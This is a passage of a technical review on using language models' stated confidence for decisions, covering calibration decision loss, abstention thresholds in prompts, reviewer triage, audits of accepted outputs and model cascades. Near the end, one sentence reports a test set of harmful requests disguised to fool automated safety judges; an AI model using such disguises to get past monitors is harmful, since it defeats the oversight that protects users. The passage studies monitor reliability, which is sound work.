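Hu and Wu define calibration decision loss (CDL) to measure how much a model's miscalibration could reduce any user's average payoff, which is useful when nobody knows who will use the model. For a given decision, they calculate how much the average payoff would rise if the user acted on r(q) instead of q. CDL is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, including those with many possible actions.

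In the umbrella example, CDL is above zero, although the person with a threshold of 50% loses nothing. Someone with a threshold just above 60% would leave the umbrella at home on days with an 80% chance of rain. If the larger of the two penalties is 1, the average loss is about 0.17. Hu and Wu prove that the largest loss in any decision between two actions is at least half of CDL, so here CDL is between about 0.17 and 0.33.

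They also prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

For a choice between two actions, the loss per case is at most (a + b) × |r − q|. Neither penalty can exceed 1, so the loss is at most 2|r − q|, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit comes from a decision whose payoff is 1 − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Correcting q raises the average payoff by the average squared calibration error, which is at least the square of the average error.

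Two models, each with an ECE of 0.01, show why the gap between these limits is wide. One model always states 99% for events that always happen. A user with a threshold just above 99% makes the wrong decision every time, so the model's CDL is at least 0.01. The other model's forecasts are spread evenly over 100 levels, and each is one percentage point too high. Any single threshold then falls between the stated and true probabilities for only about one level in 100. By Hu and Wu's bounds, this model's CDL is between 0.0001 and 0.0008. Errors concentrated at one confidence level can therefore cause some user a larger loss than the same total error spread across the range.

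Hu and Wu consider a forecaster who makes T forecasts in sequence while an adversary chooses the outcomes. Their main result is an algorithm that keeps expected CDL at most on the order of log T/√T for all decisions simultaneously. No algorithm can guarantee that ECE falls that fast, because in the worst case ECE can't fall faster than T^(−0.472).

CDL is measured in units of the largest stake, so it must be multiplied by that stake before use. In the review example, costs range from 0 to 100, so a CDL of 0.01 allows a loss of 1 per case, which equals the cost of a review. When the threshold t is low, CDL must therefore be small compared with t, and ECE must be small too.

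### Why the corrections must be simple

Nobody can reliably estimate CDL from a finite sample if the stated probabilities can take any value. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give an example with a perfectly calibrated model whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each stated probability occurs only once in a sample, so a "correction" can change it to 1 if the event happened and to 0 if it didn't. With a payoff of 1 − (q − y)², this appears to gain at least 1/9 per case, however large the sample, although the true gain from correcting this model is zero.

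Gopalan and colleagues therefore limit the corrections that count. Their version of CDL is the largest gain, over all decisions, from any correction in a chosen family. Whether this gain can be estimated from a sample depends on how many patterns of decisions the family can produce. They measure this with the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of stated probabilities for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes and no decisions. The number of cases needed to estimate the loss to within ε grows at most in proportion to d log(1/ε)/ε². Even a test that only has to tell perfect calibration from a large loss needs a number of cases that grows at least with √d.

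Corrections that never fall as q rises easily pass this test. At any threshold, such a correction gives a no decision up to some value of q and a yes decision above it, so d is 1. The restriction also makes practical sense because, as Rossellini and colleagues remark, nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%. They prove that, with a + b = 1, the most such a correction can save at any threshold is twice the Cutoff Calibration Error, the largest total error in any interval of stated probabilities.

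In the Claude Opus 4.5 forecasts, 72% of the events with an average stated probability of 64% happened, but only 54% of those with an average of 75% did. With an unrestricted correction, a decision-maker using a threshold of 0.60 would act on the lower forecasts and ignore the higher ones, which the restriction prevents. This difference accounts for the whole extra cost of 0.005 in the table above, and no rising correction could reduce the cost at that threshold. The groups are so small that the reversal could easily be due to chance.

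Gopalan and colleagues prove that limiting corrections to gradual ones, as smooth calibration error does, doesn't work. A gradual correction can move slightly above and below a threshold any number of times, and each crossing reverses the decision. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no finite sample is enough. Gradual corrections are manageable if the losses also change gradually with q, as the Brier score does, but a hard threshold breaks that condition.

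Gopalan and colleagues also allow corrections under which the cases that call for action can fall into up to k separate intervals. The number of labelled cases needed then grows roughly in proportion to k. They prove that one isotonic fit on enough data is nearly as good for every decision as the best rising correction for that decision, so users with different thresholds can share one corrected probability. Correcting within equal-count bins has a similar guarantee for the k-interval corrections, with a number of bins that grows with k².

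Bairaktari and colleagues object that any restriction on corrections is partly arbitrary and relies on hard-to-verify assumptions about the model's errors. They add that rising corrections capture only a general upward or downward bias and miss overconfidence. This seems too strong, because a rising correction can also reduce overconfidence, for example by moving 95% down to 80% and 5% up to 20%. Rising corrections do miss a calibration curve that really falls over part of the range.

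Their alternative leaves the corrections unrestricted but has users round each stated probability before acting on it. Many cases then share each value, so a sample can show how often the event happens at that value. With 10,000 cases, a simple version rounds down to one of about 22 levels, roughly five percentage points apart. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a softer form of binning whose loss can be estimated at nearly the best possible rate. Gopalan and colleagues analyse the related method of adding random noise in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*. A suitable amount of noise is about the square root of the smooth calibration error, which is two percentage points for an error of 0.0004.

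These methods suit thresholds in the middle of the range better than the company's 1%. Rounding down in five-point steps would turn a stated 3% into 0%, and the company would skip the review. Noise of two points would make the decision nearly random for many cases near the threshold. The guarantees still hold because losses are measured relative to the largest stake. Skipping the review of a case with a 3% risk loses only 2% of L, but for this company that is twice the price of a review.

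A company that knows its threshold could instead estimate the loss there directly by reviewing a random sample of 500 answers with a stated probability of 0.5%. If 3% of such answers are harmful, the sample should contain about 15 harmful ones, compared with about five at the break-even rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1.2%, the expected number is six, which is too close to five to tell the two rates apart. This matters much less, because skipping those reviews adds only 0.20 per case to the expected loss, compared with 2 per case at a true rate of 3%.

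## Abstention when the model applies the threshold

So far the company itself has compared the model's confidence with the threshold. It could instead write the threshold into the prompt and let the model decide when to answer. The company then wouldn't need to see the model's confidence, but this method works only if the model's decisions follow the threshold.

### A scoring rule in the prompt

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose telling models how each reply will be scored. Most tests give no credit for abstaining, so a guess can only raise the score. Under their rule, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is above t.

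Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the quiz that underlies some of the calibration rewards. Abstaining scores 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.90.

Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. All four models abstained more as t rose. At t = 0.50, stating the rule raised every model's score (GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18 on the penalty scale). But at 0.75 and 0.90, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

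Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. The models might instead have had reasonable probabilities but failed to compare them with t. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### What following the rule requires

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) lists three requirements for applying a threshold t. The model must have a way to abstain, have a usable estimate of the probability that its answer is right, and compare that estimate with t. Mentioning abstention in the prompt helps only with the first requirement, but it can greatly raise the abstention rate.

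If the model's probability for an answer doesn't depend on the threshold t, raising t can only turn answers into abstentions. The model should therefore never decline a question at t = 0.50 and answer it at t = 0.90. A model that always abstains also passes this check, so passing doesn't prove that a model applies the threshold.

Moon tested 12 versions of small open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, each at three stages of post-training. The main comparison used 500 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. Each prompt stated the rule, either alone or with the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained. The last four rows are larger or different models that Moon added for comparison.

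| | Rule alone, t = 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | With the extra line, t = 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 67% | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
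| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 32% | 29% | 50% | 49% | 50% |

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising t from 0.50 to 0.90 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase in t lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise with t.

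With the extra line, Qwen3-14B, Phi-4, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, yet raising t added at most 3.4 points. An abstention rate of 93% leaves little room for an increase, but this can explain only part of why t had so little effect.

The wording of the rule affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, average abstention was 24% when the prompt described the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% with two other paraphrases. It was 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and only allowed the models to say "I don't know".

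Individual decisions also broke the rule. With the rule alone, an average of 13.5% of a model's questions had a pattern of answers and abstentions across five thresholds that no fixed probability could produce, and for one version the share was 40%. Moon notes that stating the threshold could have changed the model's probabilities, and that some reversals could be noise.

With the extra line, such reversals were rare. The final version of OLMo 3 abstained at every threshold on nearly all questions, as a compliant model would if it gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. But a recalibrated confidence score put 46% of the answers above 0.50, on average across the 12 versions, and 71% of those were right. The models therefore either had far too little confidence or didn't use it to decide when to abstain.

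### Giving the model the probability

To test separately how the model compares a probability with the threshold t, Moon supplied the probability. Each prompt contained the model's own answer to one of 50 questions, a probability that the answer was correct, and the rule. The model then had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain.

At supplied probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, a compliant model gives the answer when t = 0.50 and abstains when t = 0.90. Moon measured how far the probability of giving the answer fell between these thresholds, and subtracted the fall at 20%, 40% and 95%, where the correct decision is the same at both thresholds. A model that complies perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. A model that responds gradually scores less than 1 even if its cut-offs are correct, but Moon's example of such a model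 scores 0.22.

The test doesn't purely measure how well models compare the supplied number with the threshold, because some models didn't rely fully on that number. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to P(True), their own estimate of the probability that the answer was right, as to the supplied number. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied number but still barely used the threshold. When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the problem abstractly, the average score rose to 0.182.

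Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better, with scores of 0.46 and 0.31 on 20 questions. Yet raising t hardly changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions, as the table shows. They could partly apply a threshold to a number in the prompt, but this didn't carry over to their own answers.

### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions, measured the probability each model gave to its chosen option, then asked the questions again with a fifth option for abstaining.

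GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or topic did. With no threshold in the prompt, GPT-4o abstained as if it were applying a confidence threshold of about 77%.

The researchers also changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations. They obtained the pattern by comparing cases of high and low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed towards low confidence and 7% of the time when pushed towards high confidence. This is strong evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers selected the cases by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of the abstention option, so the pattern may also contain a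 direct tendency to abstain.

In the last experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. According to the fitted model, it abstained half the time when the threshold was

1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both numbers in percent. At 80% confidence this is 46%, although a compliant model would keep answering up to a threshold of 80%. The transition was also gradual. At 80% confidence, the fitted abstention rate rises from about 53% at a threshold of 50% to 80% at a threshold of 90%, where a compliant model would go from 0% to 100%.

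GPT-4o therefore used the threshold but followed it poorly. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered every question.

### Rewards for abstaining

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that requests an answer and a confidence level, states the payoffs, and includes principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. When the model abstained, they made it give its best guess to see whether the withheld answer was right.

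Suppose a right answer earns α, a wrong one loses β and abstaining earns γ. Answering then has a higher expected payoff than abstaining when the probability of being right is above (β + γ)/(α + β). The table applies this formula to four sets of payoffs that Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Right answers given | Wrong answers withheld |
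| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 90% | 48% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 94% | 40% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 91% | 47% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 68% | 78% |

Multiplying the penalty for wrong answers by 100 raised the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to 99.4%, but GPT-5 mini's behaviour barely changed. Multiplying the reward for abstaining made it abstain much more often, but it still answered some questions when it should have answered none. The model was therefore responding to the reward for abstaining, but not to the threshold, which depends on that reward, the penalty for wrong answers and the reward for correct ones.

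This seems to conflict with Moon's results, because t in Kalai and colleagues' rule is also a reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns a reward may matter more than how large the reward is. The reward of 40 was also far outside the range Moon tested.

Removing the request for confidence reduced the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 56% to 25% and made its abstentions less well targeted at wrong answers. A simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had an even stronger effect on Llama 3 8B, which then answered only 0.2% of the questions.

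### Wrong probabilities and ignored probabilities

A bad decision can come from a calibration error or from failing to act on the probability. The table shows both for a threshold of 0.75. Losses are on a scale where a right answer scores 1.

| Model's confidence | Share right | Decision | Average loss | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 60% | Answers | 0.15 | Confidence is too high |
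| 0.60 | 60% | Answers | 0.15 | Decision ignores confidence |
| 0.90 | 90% | Abstains | 0.15 | Decision ignores confidence |
| 0.90 | 60% | Abstains | 0 | Both errors, which cancel out |

Correcting the confidence helps in the first row, provided the decision is then based on the corrected number. In the second and third rows, the confidence is already right, so there is nothing to recalibrate.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the data needed to separate the two errors. In its test, RiskEval, ten models scored 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and lost λ points for a wrong answer, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 100. The models had to state their confidence and work out the threshold for answering themselves. That threshold is λ/(1 + λ), or 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

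Abstention rates and average confidence hardly changed with the penalty. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if it had answered whenever its stated confidence exceeded the correct threshold and abstained otherwise. The table shows results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by 1 + λ, and always abstaining would score 0.

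| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied to its confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning mode | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

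Gemini 3 Flash would have recovered about 0.35 points by acting on its stated confidence. The remaining 0.169-point loss indicates miscalibration, because decisions based on calibrated probabilities can't average less than 0 under this rule. GPT-5 nano would have avoided almost all of its loss, but mainly because its confidence so rarely exceeded the threshold that it would have abstained on nearly everything.

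Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often state their uncertainty accurately but fail to use it. That failure is clear, but on Humanity's Last Exam the stated confidence was also poor, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85. None of the ten models beat always abstaining on that test, even with the threshold applied correctly. Stated confidence was more useful on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where applying the threshold to it raised all ten models' scores by 0.02 to 0.16, averaged over all penalties.

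This split depends on which measure of confidence the analyst uses. Kumaran and colleagues found that token probabilities and confidence stated in words each helped predict abstention, though the two were only weakly related. A decision that contradicts the model's stated confidence may still be based on another signal inside the model.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the conflict arises because the studies tested different things. Kumaran and colleagues mainly found that a model abstains more on questions where its confidence is lower. Moon tested whether a model abstains more on the same questions when the prompt sets a higher threshold. A model that always used a cut-off of 77%, whatever the prompt said, would show the first effect but not the second.

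GPT-4o, however, responded to the stated threshold, as did the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested. Moon tested the final versions of his four small models with the same rule on a revised set of SimpleQA questions, and none abstained detectably more at 0.90 than at 0.75. Model size therefore probably matters. In three model families, the larger model also made more use of the threshold when Moon supplied the probability.

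Size alone doesn't ensure that a model applies the threshold, though. DeepSeek-V3.2 is very large, but its abstention rate hardly changed in RiskEval. An earlier DeepSeek model of similar design gave confidence and threshold almost equal weight in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. The prompts may explain the difference. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold outright, told the model to judge its confidence before deciding, and made abstaining as easy as choosing any other option. RiskEval gave only a penalty and asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged the model to answer.

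Kumaran and colleagues' results also look more general than they are because of how they chose prompts and models. Their first threshold prompt produced almost no abstention in Gemma 3 27B for thresholds below 80%. They tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when first offered the option. Their results show that some models can use a threshold with a suitable prompt, but Moon's show that a company can't assume its own model and prompt will do so.

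The experiments also used different ranges of thresholds. A range from 0 to 100% includes instructions that amount to "always answer" and "never answer", which are easier to follow than instructions that require distinguishing 50% from 90%. None of these experiments varied model size, prompt and question format together, so they can't show how much each factor contributes.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

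Alternatively, the model must answer every question, and a program accepts only answers whose confidence is above t. Raising t then can't increase the number of accepted answers. Moon compared this with the models' own decisions, using P(True) recalibrated with an isotonic fit on other questions from the same set. The table gives averages for the 12 versions. Gains are relative to always abstaining, and the last column shows the gain from accepting every correct answer and no others.

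| t | Answered, model decides (with the extra line) | Answered, outside threshold | Gain, model decides | Gain, outside threshold | Gain, perfect selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.90 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The outside threshold was clearly better at 0.50. At 0.75 the difference could have been due to chance, and at 0.90 it was very small. The advantage at 0.50 probably came from answering more questions, not from choosing them better. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, the ones with the highest P(True) weren't clearly more accurate than the ones the models had chosen to give.

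Even with recalibration, the outside threshold achieved only about 39% of the possible gain at 0.50 and 10% at 0.75. Most of the remaining shortfall is probably due to poor discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

Recalibration has to be fitted on questions like the ones it will be used on. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the outside threshold accepted 29% of the answers at t = 0.75 and scored worse than always abstaining. It also scored 0.071 below the models' own decisions with the extra line. If those decisions scored close to always abstaining on PopQA, as they did on the two sets together, only about half of the answers the outside threshold accepted were right. The program compared every number with the threshold correctly, so the failure came entirely from wrong probabilities.

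A correction fitted on PopQA made the threshold too cautious on TriviaQA, but the corrected threshold still beat the models' own decisions by 0.104 at t = 0.50. Without recalibration, the outside threshold scored 0.650 at t = 0.75, below the 0.75 that always abstaining would have earned.

A model's own decision can also contain information that its stated confidence lacks. Zong and colleagues compared models' decisions under the full prompt with a rule that accepted the same number of answers, choosing those with the highest stated confidence. They scored each method by the share of wrong answers it withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. The models' decisions scored higher than the rule for Llama 3 8B (0.49 against 0.28) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.38 against 0.33), and slightly lower for GPT-5 mini (0.44 against 0.48). These comparisons cover only which answers each method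 selects, so they don't show whether the model follows a threshold.

### Training the decision

Moon also trained the final version of OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to the threshold in the prompt. The training examples used thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90, and recalibrated P(True) determined the correct decision for each. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.50 but only 17% at 0.30, a threshold that is easier to meet but that it hadn't seen in training.

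Training on four thresholds worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at 0.30, 27% at 0.50 and 5% at 0.75, and its decisions almost never reversed as the threshold rose. But at 0.75 it still did no better than always abstaining, and adding the harmless line "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer 93% of the questions. Applying an outside threshold to the original model beat always abstaining at 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75, but not at 0.90. At 0.75, 100 labelled answers were too few for recalibration to beat always abstaining, but 200 were enough.

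The same training with two thresholds worked on another model, Qwen 2.5 7B. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, its score on the penalty scale rose from −0.054 to 0.088, in a single training run tested on 500 questions. Moon also cites earlier work in which models each trained for one fixed penalty did better than a threshold applied outside the model when the penalty was high. A company whose threshold never changes may therefore be able to train the model to decide when to abstain, but it would have to test the result with the exact prompts it plans to use.

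## Triage and escalation to reviewers

A company with reviewers can escalate doubtful answers instead of withholding them. It can set a fixed cut-off, such as 0.90, and send reviewers every answer with confidence below it. Or it can set a fixed capacity, such as 1,000 answers a day, and send reviewers the 1,000 with the lowest confidence.

### A fixed cut-off or a fixed capacity

A fixed cut-off is a decision threshold, so the model's confidence needs to be well calibrated near it. Its drawback is that the number of reviews can vary a lot. If a new version of the model states lower confidence, reviewers may get more answers than they can check, even if the answers are as good as before.

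When review capacity is fixed, choosing which decisions to review requires only that their confidences be ranked correctly. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this kind of review on content moderation, with about 1,400 items from seven public test sets. The models decided whether to flag each item as harmful, and the least confident half of their decisions went to review. The last column of the table is derived from the two error rates.

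| Model | ECE | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half | Share of errors in the reviewed half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.197 | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |

Reviewing a random half would find 50% of the errors. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo 2 have almost the same ECE, but review is far more useful for Qwen2.5-32B because its confidence is better at ranking wrong answers below correct ones. Hu also corrected each model's overconfidence by dividing its log-odds by a constant. This cut ECE to between about a sixth and a third of its original value, but the same items still went to review.

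With a fixed review capacity, the company can't adjust the number of reviews when the number of mistakes changes. Suppose it has 10,000 answers a day, with 400 mistakes, and can review 1,000. If harder questions raise the number of mistakes to 2,000, at least 1,000 of them will go unreviewed, however good the ranking. With calibrated probabilities, the company could see that it needs more reviewers. Rounding can also create ties. If 4,000 answers share the lowest confidence, the company needs another way to choose which 1,000 to review.

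If some mistakes cost more than others, reviewers need calibrated probabilities even when they can check only a fixed number of answers. If answer A has a 2% chance of a $1,000 mistake and answer B has a 10% chance of a $100 mistake, their expected losses are $20 and $10, so the reviewer should check A first. But if the model understates A's 2% as 0.5%, A's expected loss appears to be only $5, and the reviewer checks B first.

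### When accuracy falls as confidence rises

Reviewing a fixed share of the least confident answers and reviewing every answer below a fixed cut-off both fail if accuracy is lower above the review boundary than below it. Suppose 5,000 answers have a confidence of 0.90 and are right 95% of the time, while another 5,000 have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 90% of the time. Reviewing the less confident half finds 250 mistakes and misses 500, whereas reviewing a random half would find about 375. A fixed cut-off of 0.95 selects the same answers as reviewing the less confident half.

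*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the confidence cut-off can lower agreement with people for model judges, which grade or compare the answers of other models. Each judge had to pick the answer that people preferred from 5, 10 or 20 candidates. The researchers compared pairs of cut-offs and counted how often the higher one gave lower agreement. For Qwen2.5-72B judging summaries, this happened in 14% of pairs with five candidates and 34% with 20. If confidence were unrelated to agreement, it would happen in about half. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the judge dividing its probability among more candidates.

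The reversals made it harder to set a reliable cut-off from labelled cases. With five candidates, the accepted choices reached the target agreement in 82% of trials, but with 20 they did so in only 50%. To address this, the researchers had the judge make a shortlist first, and accepted its choice only if it was far enough ahead of the others on the list. This kept reversals to at most 8% of pairs and met the target in at least 91% of trials.

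Cases that one judge declined could then go to a stronger one. With ten candidates, a sequence of three judges with 8, 70 and 120 billion parameters accepted 81% of the summary comparisons, compared with 70% for the largest judge alone. The largest judge made only 29% of the accepted decisions. People would still have to decide the 19% that all three declined.

### Mistakes among the accepted answers

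Suppose a mistake costs a company as much as 100 reviews, so it accepts outputs unread when the model's stated confidence is 0.99 or above. Of 100,000 outputs, 90,000 meet this cut-off. If the model is calibrated in that range, at most 900 of these are wrong. If only 97% are right, 2,700 are wrong, and those mistakes cost three times as much as reviewing all 90,000 outputs.

The reviewers' results may not show this. If the other 10,000 outputs have an average confidence of 80% and are right 80% of the time, reviewers find 2,000 mistakes, as many as the model's confidence implies. The company might conclude that the model is well calibrated, even though 57% of the model's mistakes are in the outputs nobody read.

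This is an example of selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Medical researchers have long known a similar problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes on diagnostic tests whose results are checked only in selected patients. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for selection often fail here. One common correction gives extra weight to labelled cases from groups that are rarely labelled. Outputs above a fixed cut-off never get a label, so this correction has no labelled cases in that range to weight.

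The company can solve this by reviewing a random sample of accepted outputs. An audit of 300 would find about nine mistakes if 97% of accepted outputs are right, and about three if 99% are. If the true error rate were 1%, only about 0.4% of audits would find nine or more. Each mistake found represents 300 in the full set, so nine would suggest about 2,700 mistakes in total, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1,200 to 5,100. The audit adds only 3% to the reviewers' workload. Customer complaints are a poor substitute because customers report only the mistakes they notice.

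*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on research data labelled by AI, criticises the common practice of checking only the records a model has flagged. It recommends reading all flagged or ambiguous records and a weighted random sample of the rest. A company can also use weights to examine a risky group more closely. If 9,000 of the 90,000 accepted outputs are about tax, a simple random sample of 300 contains only about 30 of them. The company could instead audit 150 tax outputs and 150 others. Each tax mistake found then counts as 60 mistakes, and each other mistake as 540. This makes the estimate for tax more precise but the overall estimate less precise, unless mistakes are concentrated in tax.

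### Audits that adjust the cut-off

Audits can also tell the company where to put the cut-off. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, describe a method that limits the share of all mistakes that escape review to a target α. It reviews every case below the cut-off and spot-checks each case above it with probability γ. After each mistake it finds, it moves the cut-off by

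+η(1 − γ − α)/γ if a spot check found the mistake

−ηα if an ordinary review found it

where η is a step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a mistake found in a spot check raises the cut-off 170 times as far as a mistake found in an ordinary review lowers it. The difference is so large because spot checks find only one in 20 of the mistakes above the cut-off. The upward and downward steps balance when 10% of all mistakes escape.

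Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of mistakes that escape is within (1/η + 1/γ)/n of α, where n is the expected total number of mistakes. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this margin is one percentage point for 3,000 mistakes but 30 points for 100, so the guarantee is weak when there are few mistakes. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence or even a correct ranking, but poor confidence estimates lead to more reviews. It also assumes that reviewers never overlook a mistake.

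One test used 7,040 responses to harmful requests, about 30% of them unsafe according to human ratings. GPT-5.4 judged each response eight times, and the share of "safe" votes served as its confidence. The share of unsafe responses that went unreviewed stayed close to the target. On a second set, which included requests disguised to fool automated judges, this share was slightly above the target for two of the three versions of the method. Recalibrating the confidence during use reduced the number of reviews in most experiments without weakening the guarantee.

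### Choosing the most confident answer

A company may also have the model write several answers to each question and keep the most confident one. That answer's confidence tends to be too high, because an answer can win either by being better or by having its confidence overestimated. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits the general result, the optimizer's curse, to Smith and Winkler (2006). *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overestimate when no error is shared by all the options:

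(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the answers' true chances of being right have a standard deviation of five points, and random errors in confidence also have a standard deviation of five points. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and h² is 0.5. On average, the highest confidence estimate is too high by 2.0 points with two answers, 5.4 with ten and 8.9 with 100.

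The formula assumes that each confidence equals the true value plus a random error. If a model is calibrated, its stated confidence already allows for such errors, and choosing the most confident of several unrelated answers does no harm. But several answers to the same question are related because they share its difficulty.

For example, suppose half of the questions are easy. The model gives 0.90 to all its answers to these, and 94% are right. On hard questions, it gives 0.90 to one answer in ten, and half of those are right. With one answer per question, accuracy at 0.90 is

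(0.94 + 0.1 × 0.50) / 1.1 = 90%

so the model is perfectly calibrated there. If it writes ten answers to each question and its confidence varies independently between them, about 65% of the hard questions have at least one answer at 0.90. Many more hard questions then reach that level, and accuracy there falls to 77%. The company therefore needs to audit the answers that remain after this selection, because a calibration curve from single answers no longer applies.

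### Passing cases to a larger model

The reviewer can also be a larger, more expensive model. In such a cascade, a small model gives a decision and a confidence, and the larger model decides the cases where that confidence is below a cut-off. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades at Khan Academy, an education non-profit, pairing small and larger models from the same developer. The models decided whether students' explanations in conversations about mathematics met a given criterion. Three experts had judged each of the 2,100 cases. Agreement with the experts was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

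| Small model | AUROC | ECE | Cases passed on | Kappa, small model alone | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.042 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 0.073 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 0.097 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

The Claude cascade cost 76% less than using the large model for everything, and the GPT cascade 49% less. Neither had a statistically detectable loss of agreement. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, nearly always close to 100%, which left few possible cut-offs. Its cascade was clearly worse than the large model alone.

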